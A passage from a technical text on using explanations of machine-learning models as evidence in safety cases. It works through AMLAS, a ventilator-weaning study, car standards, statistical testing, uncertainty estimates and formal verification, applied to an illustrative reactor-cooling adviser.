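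Their worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease. One neural network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and a second uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and referral. Ward and Habli claim only that clinicians can follow the system's overall logic, because clinicians too identify the tissues before making a diagnosis. Neither network is itself explained. They consider this explanation faithful by definition, since it explains the system's structure. That is correct for the structure, but a clinician who has checked the map still does not know how the second network uses it.

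The reactor's engineers could divide the adviser in a similar way. One network would estimate how much unreacted material is in the vessel, and conventional software would calculate the margin to the temperature limit. A process engineer could check the estimate against a heat balance and review the software's code. This design is stronger than the retinal system's because only the first step is opaque.

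Ward and Habli had not yet evaluated their pattern with developers, so there is little evidence about how well it works in practice.

The right time to give an explanation also depends on who will read it. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) place a regulator's explanation before the prediction, an expert user's alongside it and an accident investigator's afterwards. In their hospital example, one attribution method took about one to two minutes on a modest computer, which is fast enough for an investigator but too slow for the reactor's 2-second limit.

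McDermid and colleagues also point out that explanations describe a model's behaviour without justifying it. An attribution may show that the adviser gives coolant flow a large weight, but the adviser does so because this reduced the error in training. Whether that makes it safe depends on people's decisions, such as which batches to include and how to penalise a missed runaway. The safety case must record those decisions and the reasons for them.

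### Where explanations enter AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, produces such a record. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a pattern for part of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system for cars, counts 34 pieces of evidence. The table applies the stages to the reactor.

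| Stage | Task | Example for the reactor's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Assign safety requirements to the component | Warn of a loss of cooling in time for the operator to stop the feed |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for the model | Warn at least five minutes before the temperature reaches 100 °C, even if one sensor has failed |
| 3. Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Include every way the cooling can fail, at several feed rates and fill levels |
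| 4. Learning | Train the model and record the reasons for each choice | Explain why a neural network was chosen over a heat balance |
| 5. Verification | Check the model against its requirements | Test it on batches that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the whole system | Run it on the plant's own computer with live signals |

Developers may go through the stages several times, for example if verification reveals a gap in the data. In the first stage, they must also consider automation bias and any protection that other equipment provides. The reactor's ordinary alarm makes safety less dependent on the adviser, but only if the crew continues to respond to the alarm.

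AMLAS always requires evidence of performance and robustness (the ability to cope with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data), but it does not always require an explanation. Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint". It may be crucial to whether people accept a model, but it counts as a safety requirement only if the developer links it clearly to a safety outcome. Their argument pattern has branches for performance and robustness, and developers can add others.

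The owner can establish that link for the reactor's adviser, because unfaithful explanations count towards the allowance for operator failure, so faithfulness is a numerical safety requirement. A production optimiser behind fixed limits has no such link, because nobody acts on its explanations and the limits hold whatever it does. Its explanations therefore do not belong among the safety requirements, though the owner may still want them.

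Explanations can also help in the fourth stage. Hawkins and colleagues note that for medical problems with few inputs, decision trees and related models can be a better choice than neural networks because clinicians can understand the basis for a decision. A developer who chooses a neural network should record what it does better and how people will examine it.

The method covers only the machine-learning component. It takes the plant's safety requirements as given, an assumption stated in the argument, so an error in the hazard analysis carries over into an otherwise complete case. It concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it fits the adviser better than a controller trained by reinforcement learning. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace,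 but does not list any in process plants.

### A model that advises on ventilators

The most detailed example of explanations as evidence comes from intensive care. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Jia, McDermid and colleagues used hospital records to train a neural network that predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction be timely.

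Jia and colleagues first decided whether to use a neural network. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, the network scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, which people can usually interpret directly, and 0.808 for a decision tree. They chose the network and used separate methods to explain it. Three of these methods supplied evidence for claims in the safety argument.

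| Claim | Explanation method | Result | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Some patients in the training data made a wrong prediction more likely | Evidence for other training choices |
| The model relies on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT | The most important factors matched medical knowledge | A test that the ranking is faithful to this network |
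| The model is robust | Counterfactuals from a program called DiCE | At least five of 25 inputs changed before the prediction did | Results for more than one patient |

#### Finding harmful training data

Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to include patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours in the training data. Doctors may have removed the tube too early in these cases, and the network could learn to make the same mistake. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and the accuracy of the two differed only slightly. They then chose a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the reintubated patients correctly predicted that ventilation should continue, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off the ventilator.

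Influence functions estimate which training records caused such an error, without retraining the network for each record. The influence of a training record z on the error for a test patient is:

influence = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the error, ∇L shows how the error changes with the network's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training error. A positive influence means that giving the record more weight would increase the error for the test patient. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients who had needed the tube again. More of these patients' most influential records were harmful than helpful, so Jia and colleagues excluded the group.

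This is useful evidence for a decision that the accuracy figures could not settle. But it is weak, because it comes from one test patient, and three records in 15 mean little without a figure for how common such patients were in the training data.

The reactor's records could have a similar problem. In some past batches, an operator stopped the feed after an alarm and prevented a runaway. If the developer labels these batches "no runaway", the adviser may learn that dangerous readings are harmless. When the adviser wrongly gives no warning, influence functions could identify these batches, and a process engineer could correct their labels.

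#### Checking what the model relies on

DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares each node's activity in the network with its activity for a reference input. The input with the highest average importance across all patients was the score on a sedation and agitation scale. The next four were the oxygen concentration supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ranking, and Jia and colleagues used it as evidence that the network had learned a valid clinical association.

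The evidence has weak points. The reference input set every factor to its minimum, a combination that almost certainly no real patient has. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the network relies on different factors. Jia and colleagues give technical reasons for choosing DeepLIFT but report no faithfulness test on this network.

How much a sensible ranking proves depends on how often a flawed model would produce one too. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the reactor's adviser is sound or that it relies on a quirk of the simulator. Suppose also that a sound adviser produces a sensible ranking 95% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time. After a sensible ranking, the probability of a flaw is:

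(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24

After a strange ranking, it is:

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.93

The strange ranking is much stronger evidence. If the method produced sensible rankings for 90% of flawed models, a sensible ranking would reduce the probability of a flaw only from 0.50 to 0.49, and the assessor could ignore that ranking. The developer can estimate this percentage by deliberately training flawed models and counting how often a process engineer detects the flaw from the ranking.

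#### Checking robustness

For one 78-year-old patient, the network gave a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. DiCE produced three sets of readings that were similar to the patient's but brought the score below 0.5, changing five, nine and five inputs. In all three, the patient had successfully completed a breathing trial, one airway pressure was lower and the ventilator was in a different mode.

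Jia and colleagues take the five changes as a sign of robustness for this patient, but say a claim about the model would need many more patients. Counting changed inputs is also crude, because five tiny changes may matter less than one large one. They recommend a distance that accounts for the size of each change. For the reactor, an engineer would want to know whether a half-degree drift in one sensor can cancel a warning.

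#### Why the explanations are not enough

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves. One reason is that an explanation of a complex model simplifies it. They note from earlier work that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. Researchers also disagree about how to evaluate explanation methods, and the same method can do well in one evaluation and poorly in another. Even an accurate explanation only describes the model's behaviour, so a clinician still has to judge whether it is acceptable.

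The safety argument leaves the claims about data quality and technical validation undeveloped. Jia and colleagues see no role for explanations in technical validation, which covers whether the software is correctly built and gives repeatable results. They recommend validating the software with established methods such as code analysis and test coverage. They also expect that clinical trials will often be necessary before hospitals use such a model. Nobody had used the network on patients when Jia and colleagues wrote the paper.

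### What the car standards ask for

Car makers have more detailed guidance on safety arguments for AI than plant owners do. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in the safety-related functions of cars. It states that the technology is too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements, so it concentrates on the principles for building an argument for each project. One clause covers assurance arguments, including categories of evidence and the role of numerical targets, and an annex gives an example. The specification does not apply to plants, but a plant's assessor will recognise much of it because it adapts the general framework of ISO/IEC TR 5469.

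*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) reports that Annex D of the specification treats explainability as a safety-related property. ISO labels that annex informative, so it provides guidance and does not require car makers to explain their models. The specification does require the safety analysis to identify the AI errors that can cause harm, along with the faults and weaknesses behind them. A triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in the AI, which produces an error that can spread through the system.

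Priyadershi and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA examined which explanation methods can supply this kind of evidence. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS and three car standards: ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 on functional safety, and ISO 21448 on hazards that can arise without a fault. They scored six classes of method by the type of output each produces, regardless of how well the method is implemented.

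| Class of method | Output | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Graph of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path of influence | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Changed input that gives another result | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of inputs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation text | Written action, target and reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
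| GradCAM | Map of influential image regions | 2 | 3 | 14 |

At each stage of development, a method scored two points for each criterion it satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. The advantage of causal methods is the best score with one minus the best score without one, divided by the maximum possible score. This is (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5% for hazard identification, which has four criteria, and 50% for both data management and incident investigation. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages, and SHAP was suitable for defining safety requirements and for verification.

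#### Why a ranked list is not a causal chain

One criterion for hazard identification requires a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A ranked list cannot meet this criterion, even if its numbers are accurate, because it contains no directed paths.

In the two-signal version of the reactor model, the Shapley values were 0.45 for temperature and 0.35 for coolant flow. The pump may have stopped, which reduced the flow and so raised the temperature. Or a faulty controller may be overfeeding the reactor, which raises the temperature, while a failed meter reports too little coolant flow. If the readings are the same in both cases, the model's output and the Shapley values are also the same, so the operator would get the same list for two accidents that need different repairs.

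Priyadershi and colleagues base the distinction on the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates questions about association from questions about intervention. SHAP varies only the readings given to the model, so it does not show what would happen if someone changed the plant. Resetting the coolant flow in the data may cancel the warning without cooling the reactor. A causal model can represent that difference because it contains an arrow from the pump to the flow and another from the flow to the temperature.

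This argument seems right about what a list can contain, but an explanation method may not have to supply the chain. Engineers have already used their knowledge of the plant to record in the reactor's hazard analysis that a stopped pump can lead to a runaway. An attribution could then show whether the adviser responds to a particular link in that chain. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that they use "causal" in Pearl's strict sense and that other readings would favour causal methods less.

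#### How well the causal model worked

A causal graph with wrong arrows would still satisfy the criterion, because the scores depend only on the type of output. The authors did all the scoring themselves, but plan to repeat it with two or three outside raters, who would first score the methods independently. For the three stages where causal methods led, lowering any one score by one step would not change the conclusion.

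They also ran three of the six classes on a driving model, using 1,996 real clips with seven kinds of disturbance added. Their causal model contained a path from disturbance to driving error for brightness, darkness and random noise, but not for fog, rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor. Loosening the statistical threshold added a path for fog. A simple comparison of clips with and without each disturbance showed an effect for all seven, so the missing paths reflected a weakness in the fitted model and did not mean that those disturbances were harmless.

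Identifying the disturbance from its later effects worked 30.4% of the time, no better than always naming the most common disturbance (30.8%). In a set of failures where the driving model's written reasoning had not changed, SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five inputs 52.9% of the time. In one example, the car departed from its intended path by 32 metres after a change in brightness. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's anomaly signal flagged a symptom rather than the cause.

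The scores give a plant owner reason to reject a Shapley ranking as the sole evidence for a claim about causes, but they do not justify accepting a causal model without testing its arrows. A ranking can still help engineers choose which disturbances to investigate, and Priyadershi and colleagues recommend this use where the available causal model is weak.

### Recording explanations in the safety documents

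Explanations are easier to assess if they appear in documents that the assessor already reads. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes this for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). NHS safety standards require a hazard log and a clinical safety case but do not define what evidence an explanation should provide. The framework, an independent researcher's proposal rather than an NHS document, adds explanations at five points: hazard identification, verification, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release.

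The worked example is a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. A SHAP analysis shows that the model relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records this in the hazard log because the model might miss unusual cases. After the developers add data and retrain the model, the feature ranking is more balanced, and they put the new analysis in the safety case.

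The first half of this example is more convincing, because an odd ranking is a good reason to record a hazard and investigate it. A balanced ranking does not show that the model now misses fewer cases of sepsis, so the hazard entry should stay open until tests on unusual patients show that it does. Gigiu regards explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive". Nobody has yet tried the framework in a working hospital.

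Regulators have not settled the matter either. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, ran a workshop on explainability in March 2025, but its *AI Airlock simulation workshops* (2025) states that the resulting documents are not formal guidance.

The safety concept is the reactor's equivalent of the hazard log. If an attribution shows that the adviser depends on the stirrer motor's current, the engineers should list the failure of that measurement there as a hazard and state what protects against it.

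### A safety-case fragment for the reactor's adviser

A safety case also has to explain why its evidence supports a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects evidence to a claim. For an attribution, the rule might be that a model that uses heat removal to detect cooling failures in the simulator will also detect them in the plant. An assessor can challenge this rule even if the attribution is accurate.

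The main claim in the fragment below is that, with the adviser running, the operator fails to stop the feed in time after at most one in ten losses of cooling. The claim applies to the severe recipe in this vessel, with one frozen version of the adviser and a trained crew that has 12 minutes to act. The ordinary alarm and the SIL 2 trip remain in service. The operating procedure allows the operator to spend up to a minute checking one instrument on the console before stopping the feed. The figures are illustrative.

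| Supporting claim | Evidence | What an explanation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A. The adviser warns early enough | Simulated cooling failures that the developers have never seen, with a warning at least five minutes before 100 °C in each | Nothing directly |
| B. The adviser responds to signs that a real cooling failure would also produce | Attributions for 200 warnings, reviewed by a process engineer, and recordings of real pump shutdowns | Part of the evidence |
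| C. The operator gets an explanation that is good enough for the decision | Reset test on 93 warnings and 120 trials with operators | It is the subject of the claim |
| D. Operators stop the feed in time | 46 drills with no more than one failure, including drills with wrong explanations and missing warnings | Nothing directly, but the drills include its effects |

Claim B connects the simulator to the plant. Claim A can hold for every simulated failure and still be of little use if the adviser has learned a pattern that exists only in the simulator. Attributions can reveal some of these cases, such as when the adviser relies on the batch number.

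Attributions cannot support Claim A, because they do not show how many failures the adviser missed. Engineers can ask why the adviser gave no warning only after they have found a case where it should have. Attributions also cannot support Claim D, because a faithful explanation does not guarantee that a tired operator will act on it.

#### A counter-argument

An assessor might object to Claim B because a failing pump in the simulator stops at once and the coolant flow drops to zero within seconds, whereas a worn pump in the plant may lose flow over ten minutes. The adviser may have learned to recognise the sudden drop, and would then warn too late about the slow one.

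The attributions do not resolve this objection, because they only list the signals the adviser uses, and the flaw is in how it uses the right signal. They identify coolant flow, which is both faithful and sensible, and the process engineer approves them. The reset test also passes, because restoring the normal flow cancels the warning. The recordings do not help if the crew simply switched the pump off, since the flow then drops suddenly too.

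A counterfactual can address the objection more directly. The engineers take a simulated failure, keep the same final flow, spread the fall over ten minutes and recalculate the temperatures to match. If the adviser now warns too late, the objection is correct and they have to withdraw Claim B. They also have to withdraw Claim A, because its test data contained no slow failures. If the warning still comes in time, they need to test a set of slow failures at different feed rates and fill levels, because one example is not enough.

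#### If the explanation is unfaithful

Suppose the reset test finds 14 unfaithful explanations among the 93 warnings, or about 15%. Claim C then fails. Claim B loses the support of the attributions, because the process engineer may have approved descriptions that do not match what the adviser does. Claim B may still be true, but only the recordings of pump shutdowns now support it. Claim A is unaffected, since its tests did not use explanations.

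The effect on Claim D depends on which explanations the owner used in the drills. If they came from the same software and were wrong about as often as in the reset test, the drill results already include the harm. If trainers wrote correct explanations by hand, the owner has to repeat the drills.

The main claim is then in doubt too. Under the pessimistic assumption that operators always fail after an unfaithful explanation, and otherwise fail once in 20 times, their probability of failure is:

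0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.19

With 0.1 cooling failures a year and a trip PFD of 0.005, a runaway happens about 0.000096 times a year, almost twice the tolerable frequency.

The owner could look for a better explanation method, remove the explanations and show only the warning, or change the procedure so that the operator always stops the feed before reading the explanation. If new drills confirm that operators fail only once in 20 times under the changed procedure, the frequency falls to 0.000025 a year, and the main claim no longer depends on Claim C. The owner still needs Claim C for a separate argument about what the operator does next, such as restarting the stirrer.

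## Can testing replace explanation?

In the safety case for the reactor's adviser, explanations did not directly support the claims that the adviser warns early enough and that operators respond in time. Both claims depend on tests, so an owner might ask whether to drop the explanations and spend the money on more testing.

Some specialists believe that nobody can prove functional safety without understanding why an AI system behaves as it does. Others consider measured performance, uncertainty estimates and formal proofs of selected properties stronger evidence than any explanation available today.

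### The argument for understanding

TU Chemnitz's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des WIR!-Projekts KI-bezogene Test- und Zulassungsmethoden (SRCC-KI)* concludes that the proof of functional safety depends largely on whether people can explain the AI. It is the final report of a German project that ran from August 2020 to January 2022 and studied how to approve AI for safety-related uses on railways. The project's two examples were a camera system that detects obstacles on the track and a system that locates trains using a fibre-optic cable.

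Rail engineers validate conventional software by tests and by analysis, in which they trace each requirement from the specification through the design to the code. A learned model has no such trail, so TU Chemnitz asks instead for an analytical proof that the model has learned the right thing, backed up by tests. A trial in service cannot replace this proof, because the purpose of a trial is to build confidence in a system that has already passed validation.

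The required failure rates strengthen the argument. When the fibre-optic system reports whether a section of track is clear, and a separate system checks the report for plausibility, the tolerable rate of dangerous failures is one per 100 million hours (SIL 3). Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence from operation alone would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years for one installation.

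However, the project found no way to provide the analytical proof. The team considered training a network together with a decision tree that people can check, but dropped the idea because such trees would probably be too simple for the rail examples. The team also left open how to work out from a model's parameters what it has learned. The report therefore shows why understanding would be valuable, but not that current explanation methods provide it. The team instead suggested combining diverse models or adding a separate monitor.

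### The argument for measured performance

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) sets out the opposing view. It draws on a certification scheme that the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA developed with a university and a software research centre. The paper argues that any assessment should centre on a statistical definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and tests of the final model on independent random samples.

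For a model that trips the reactor, the definition would cover the recipe, the vessel, the sensors and every way the cooling can fail, with the frequency of each. The minimum performance would be the PFD of 0.005 from the risk calculation. This approach is attractive because it measures how often the model fails, which the owner has to demonstrate. TÜV AUSTRIA has a commercial interest in the approach because it sells certificates based on it, but the argument is sound without its endorsement.

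Nuclear regulators have long been more cautious about software in general. According to guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), it is widely accepted that a safety assessment must examine how developers specified, designed and wrote the software, as well as verify and test the finished code. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 takes a similar approach to AI. It concentrates on analysing how developers built the system, because testing a learned model is not always complete. It describes the alternative, extracting understandable knowledge from the finished model, as generally harder.

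### What practitioners told two research teams

*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports on 36 remote interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. The researchers, who all worked at Siemens, prepared hypotheses for each professional role and sorted the answers by stage of development.

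Some interviewees favoured certification through black-box testing on datasets that only the certifying body holds, and thought certifiers needed no details beyond function, performance and statistics. Others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand their models in depth. Interviewees credited explanation methods with helping to find errors and support audits, but their answers suggested that the methods could not establish a safety claim by themselves. Safety engineers were mostly unfamiliar with these methods.

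Decker and colleagues do not report how many people took each side. The sample included only two certification engineers and two or three safety engineers (the paper's text and table differ), so the study is better evidence of what AI developers expect than of what certifiers will accept.

Between January and March 2024, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 17 people with ties to Germany, Austria or Switzerland for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024). They recruited people from their own networks who knew about both certification and explainable AI (XAI), and excluded two who lacked expertise. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts.

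The 15 remaining experts reported that explanation methods had helped them find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data. One group expected explanations to matter little in certification, either because performance thresholds already exist or because the methods are not robust or complete enough. The other group, which included people who had used the methods successfully, wanted them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost everyone agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, or at least not without user studies.

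Two experts raised a problem for any safety case that contains explanations. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and assume the evidence itself is correct. But an explanation method can produce false evidence even if the manufacturer is honest, so certifiers would have to examine how the manufacturer generated the explanations. Many certifiers lack the expertise to do this.

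*Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, an August 2024 white paper by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues from two Fraunhofer institutes, is based on the same interviews with 15 people, so it does not independently confirm the first paper. They see considerable scope for methods other than explanation: estimating a model's uncertainty, formally verifying selected properties, using AI to help test AI, and checking outputs against physical laws. Physical checks suit the reactor well, because a heat balance can expose an impossible estimate. They also expect explanations to add real value during development.

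### How many failure-free tests support a PFD

Suppose the model replaces the reactor's trip and the owner wants to show by testing that its PFD is below p. If the true PFD is p, the model handles one randomly chosen demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a model that only just misses the target should have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

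(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small values of p, n is roughly 3/p. The last column of the table assumes the reactor's rate of 0.1 cooling failures a year.

| PFD to support | Failure-free demands needed | Years on one reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 290 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2,990 |
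| 0.005 | 598 | 5,980 |
| 0.0005 | 5,990 | 59,900 |

Even 100 identical reactors would take about 60 years to produce the 598 demands needed to demonstrate a PFD of 0.005, so the demands have to come from simulation.

The test is also hard to pass. A model with a PFD of 0.0025, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of completing 598 demands without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need a PFD of about 0.00018. The owner can allow for failures by planning a larger test from the start. Allowing one failure raises the number of demands to 947.

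With a larger test set, a model can fail many times and still pass. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a model that recognises stop signs and must miss fewer than 149 in a test of 100,000 images. At 95% confidence, 148 misses would support the claim that the miss rate is below about 0.0017. A plant owner with a fast simulator could run a test of that size, but an assessor would still want to know what the failures had in common.

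### How the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the demands are independent, that they represent the demands the plant will produce, and that the model does not change.

#### Independence

A frozen model gives the same answer to the same inputs, so repeating a simulated failure adds no information, and running near-copies of it adds little. Suppose engineers simulate 20 cooling failures and run each from about 30 slightly different starting temperatures. If the model always passes or fails all the variations of a failure, the 598 runs amount to 20 independent tests. Twenty passes support a PFD no lower than 0.14, which is too high for any SIL.

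Conventional testers partly address this by dividing the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and testing a few examples from each. An expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues pointed out that such classes are difficult to find for a learned model. An engineer may regard two pump failures as the same event, while the model responds to a small difference between them. Random sampling from the whole input range avoids the need for these classes, but someone then has to specify the range and the frequencies of the inputs.

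#### Representative demands

The owner could derive these frequencies from the plant's risk assessment. Researchers from two American national laboratories and a Korean institute did this in a study for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. They used a test reactor's risk assessment to define the conditions in which its digital control system would have to act, so that they could estimate the system's failure probability. The system was conventional, but the method would also work for a learned trip.

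The difficulty is how accurate the list must be. A demand is either of a kind that the tests cover or of a kind that they leave out, so:

PFD ≤ probability of failure on a covered demand + share of demands left out

If the tests support a PFD of 0.0025 for covered demands, which takes 1,197 failure-free runs, the omitted kinds must make up no more than 0.25% of real demands to meet the target of 0.005. A plant whose cooling fails once in ten years has too few recorded failures to establish this. Suppose the simulator contains only sudden pump failures, one real failure in 20 is gradual, and the model misses every gradual one. The model then passes every simulated test, but its PFD is at least 0.05, ten times the target.

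Engineers also need evidence that the simulator is reliable. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists four things to check: whether the simulator suits the purpose, whether it can reveal the relevant faults, whether its code is correct, and whether its results agree with physical tests. For the reactor, engineers could compare simulated temperatures with recordings of real pump shutdowns. But they have no recordings of a real runaway, so the simulator's accuracy is least certain in the most important conditions.

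Testers often include rare but severe events more frequently than they occur, as the technical report recommends. They must then weight the results by the real frequencies before stating a probability of failure on demand (PFD), so they again need to know those frequencies.

#### An unchanged model

If the model fails a run and the developer retrains it, the count starts again at zero. The developer also needs new test demands, because passing a test whose answers influenced the training proves little.

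Selecting a version by its test results causes a less obvious error. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, each with a PFD of 0.005, tests each on its own random set of 598 demands and submits one that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The assessor therefore needs the results of every version, including the rejected ones.

### What uncertainty estimates add

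An uncertainty estimate indicates how likely the model is to be wrong about a particular input. One common way to get it is to train several networks and measure how much their answers differ. Another is to switch off random parts of one network and repeat the calculation. A program outside the model, called an uncertainty wrapper, can also estimate how reliable each output is.

These estimates can help with demands that the tests left out. If the reactor model flags a gradual pump failure as unfamiliar, the system can close the feed valves without relying on the model's output. In the example where one failure in 20 is gradual, a detector that flags 90% of the gradual failures would reduce their contribution to the PFD from 0.05 to 0.005. That contribution alone would use up the whole target, so the detector would have to flag more than 90% of them.

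The owner also has to prove with statistical tests that the uncertainty estimates are right. To support the claim that the model is wrong in fewer than 0.5% of the cases it rates as reliable, the owner needs 598 such cases without an error, drawn from realistic demands. The estimates are most useful when a false alarm costs little, because the owner can then set a cautious threshold and accept some unnecessary shutdowns.

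### What formal verification proves

A test of 598 demands examines 598 points in the input space, whereas formal verification can cover every input in a specified range. A verifier receives the trained network, the permitted inputs and a condition on the output, then tries to prove that the condition holds for all of those inputs or to find one that violates it.

A tiny network with one input shows how this works. Let x be the share of normal cooling that the reactor has lost, and let the network calculate:

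score = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The engineers want proof that the score is at least 0.35, the warning threshold, whenever the reactor has lost at least 60% of its cooling. For x between 0.6 and 1, the first term lies between 0.6 and 1 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5. Treating the terms separately, the verifier can guarantee only a score of at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it divides the range into four pieces, each 0.1 wide. From 0.6 to 0.7, the guaranteed minimum is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the other three pieces give the same result. Since 0.4 is above 0.35, this proves the condition for every x in the range.

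Dividing the range of each of 20 signals into four pieces would create about a trillion combinations. Modern tools avoid checking most of them by tracking how the terms rise and fall together, and they split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

#### The size of network that verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests tools for verifying neural networks. In 2025, eight teams took part on 25 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and a vision transformer, a newer type of image model.

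Network size is only part of the difficulty. A typical problem is to determine whether a classifier gives the same answer for all small changes to one image, which are a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. Each problem has a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark cannot total more than six hours. A tool scores ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing if it runs out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. A benchmark can therefore include a large network even if the tools cannot settle every question about it. The reactor's network, with many thousands of parameters, is far smaller than VGG-16, so its size is probably not the main obstacle.

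A proof may fail to hold in the plant because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition used to allow a tolerance for rounding, so a proof and a counterexample to the same property could both count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs, but borderline results can still depend on the software that runs the network. The reactor's engineers should therefore leave a margin by proving a score of, say, 0.36 instead of 0.35.

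#### Why a proof still needs a specification

A verifier can prove only what someone has specified, so the engineers must describe every combination of reactor readings that counts as a loss of cooling. If they give a simple range for each signal, the verifier also checks combinations that no reactor can produce, and may report a counterexample that will never occur. If they exclude too many combinations, the proof may not cover an accident that could happen. Engineers face the same difficulty when they choose representative tests, but for verification they don't need to know how often each demand occurs.

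Proving that small input changes do not affect a model's answer is easier to specify but establishes less. A model that consistently gives no warning around a dangerous set of readings would pass.

More useful properties come from the chemistry. For example, the estimated runaway probability should never fall when the coolant flow drops and everything else stays the same. To check this, a verifier has to compare two runs of the same network. The competition's old format for writing properties could not express such a comparison. Ladner and colleagues say its successor, released in 2026, addresses this and other gaps.

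Even this proof would not show that the model warns in time, because timing depends on how the vessel heats up. To show that, the engineers would also need a model of the reactor, and the result would be only as reliable as the reactor model.

### Which gaps an explanation can fill

Explanations are most useful where the tests share a flaw with the training data. A model that has learned to recognise simulated cooling failures by their batch numbers will pass all 598 tests from the same simulator. Another 100,000 runs would not reveal the error, but an attribution can do so within minutes. According to Fresz and colleagues, the car safety standard ISO 21448 recommends this kind of check. Developers can analyse whether decisions rest on relevant data instead of artefacts, and use the result as a pass or fail criterion.

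The explanation only suggests which signal to examine. Once engineers suspect the batch number, they no longer need the explanation. They can swap the numbers in the test batches and count the failures, or use a verifier to try to prove that the number never changes the decision. The simplest solution is to remove the number from the inputs and retrain the model.

Some flaws do not show up in an explanation. Fresz and colleagues note in their white paper that the important information in time series often lies in the frequencies of a signal, which common attribution methods do not examine. Suppose the model recognises stirrer trouble from a vibration in the motor current that exists only in the simulator. An attribution may highlight the current without showing that the model relies on that vibration.

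An explanation also cannot supply a failure rate. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model relies on a quirk of the simulator and would fail in every real loss of cooling. Simulated tests cannot reduce this probability, because the flawed model passes them too. If a process engineer then finds the attributions sensible, the rates assumed earlier (95% for sound models and 30% for flawed ones) reduce the probability of the flaw to:

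(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.034

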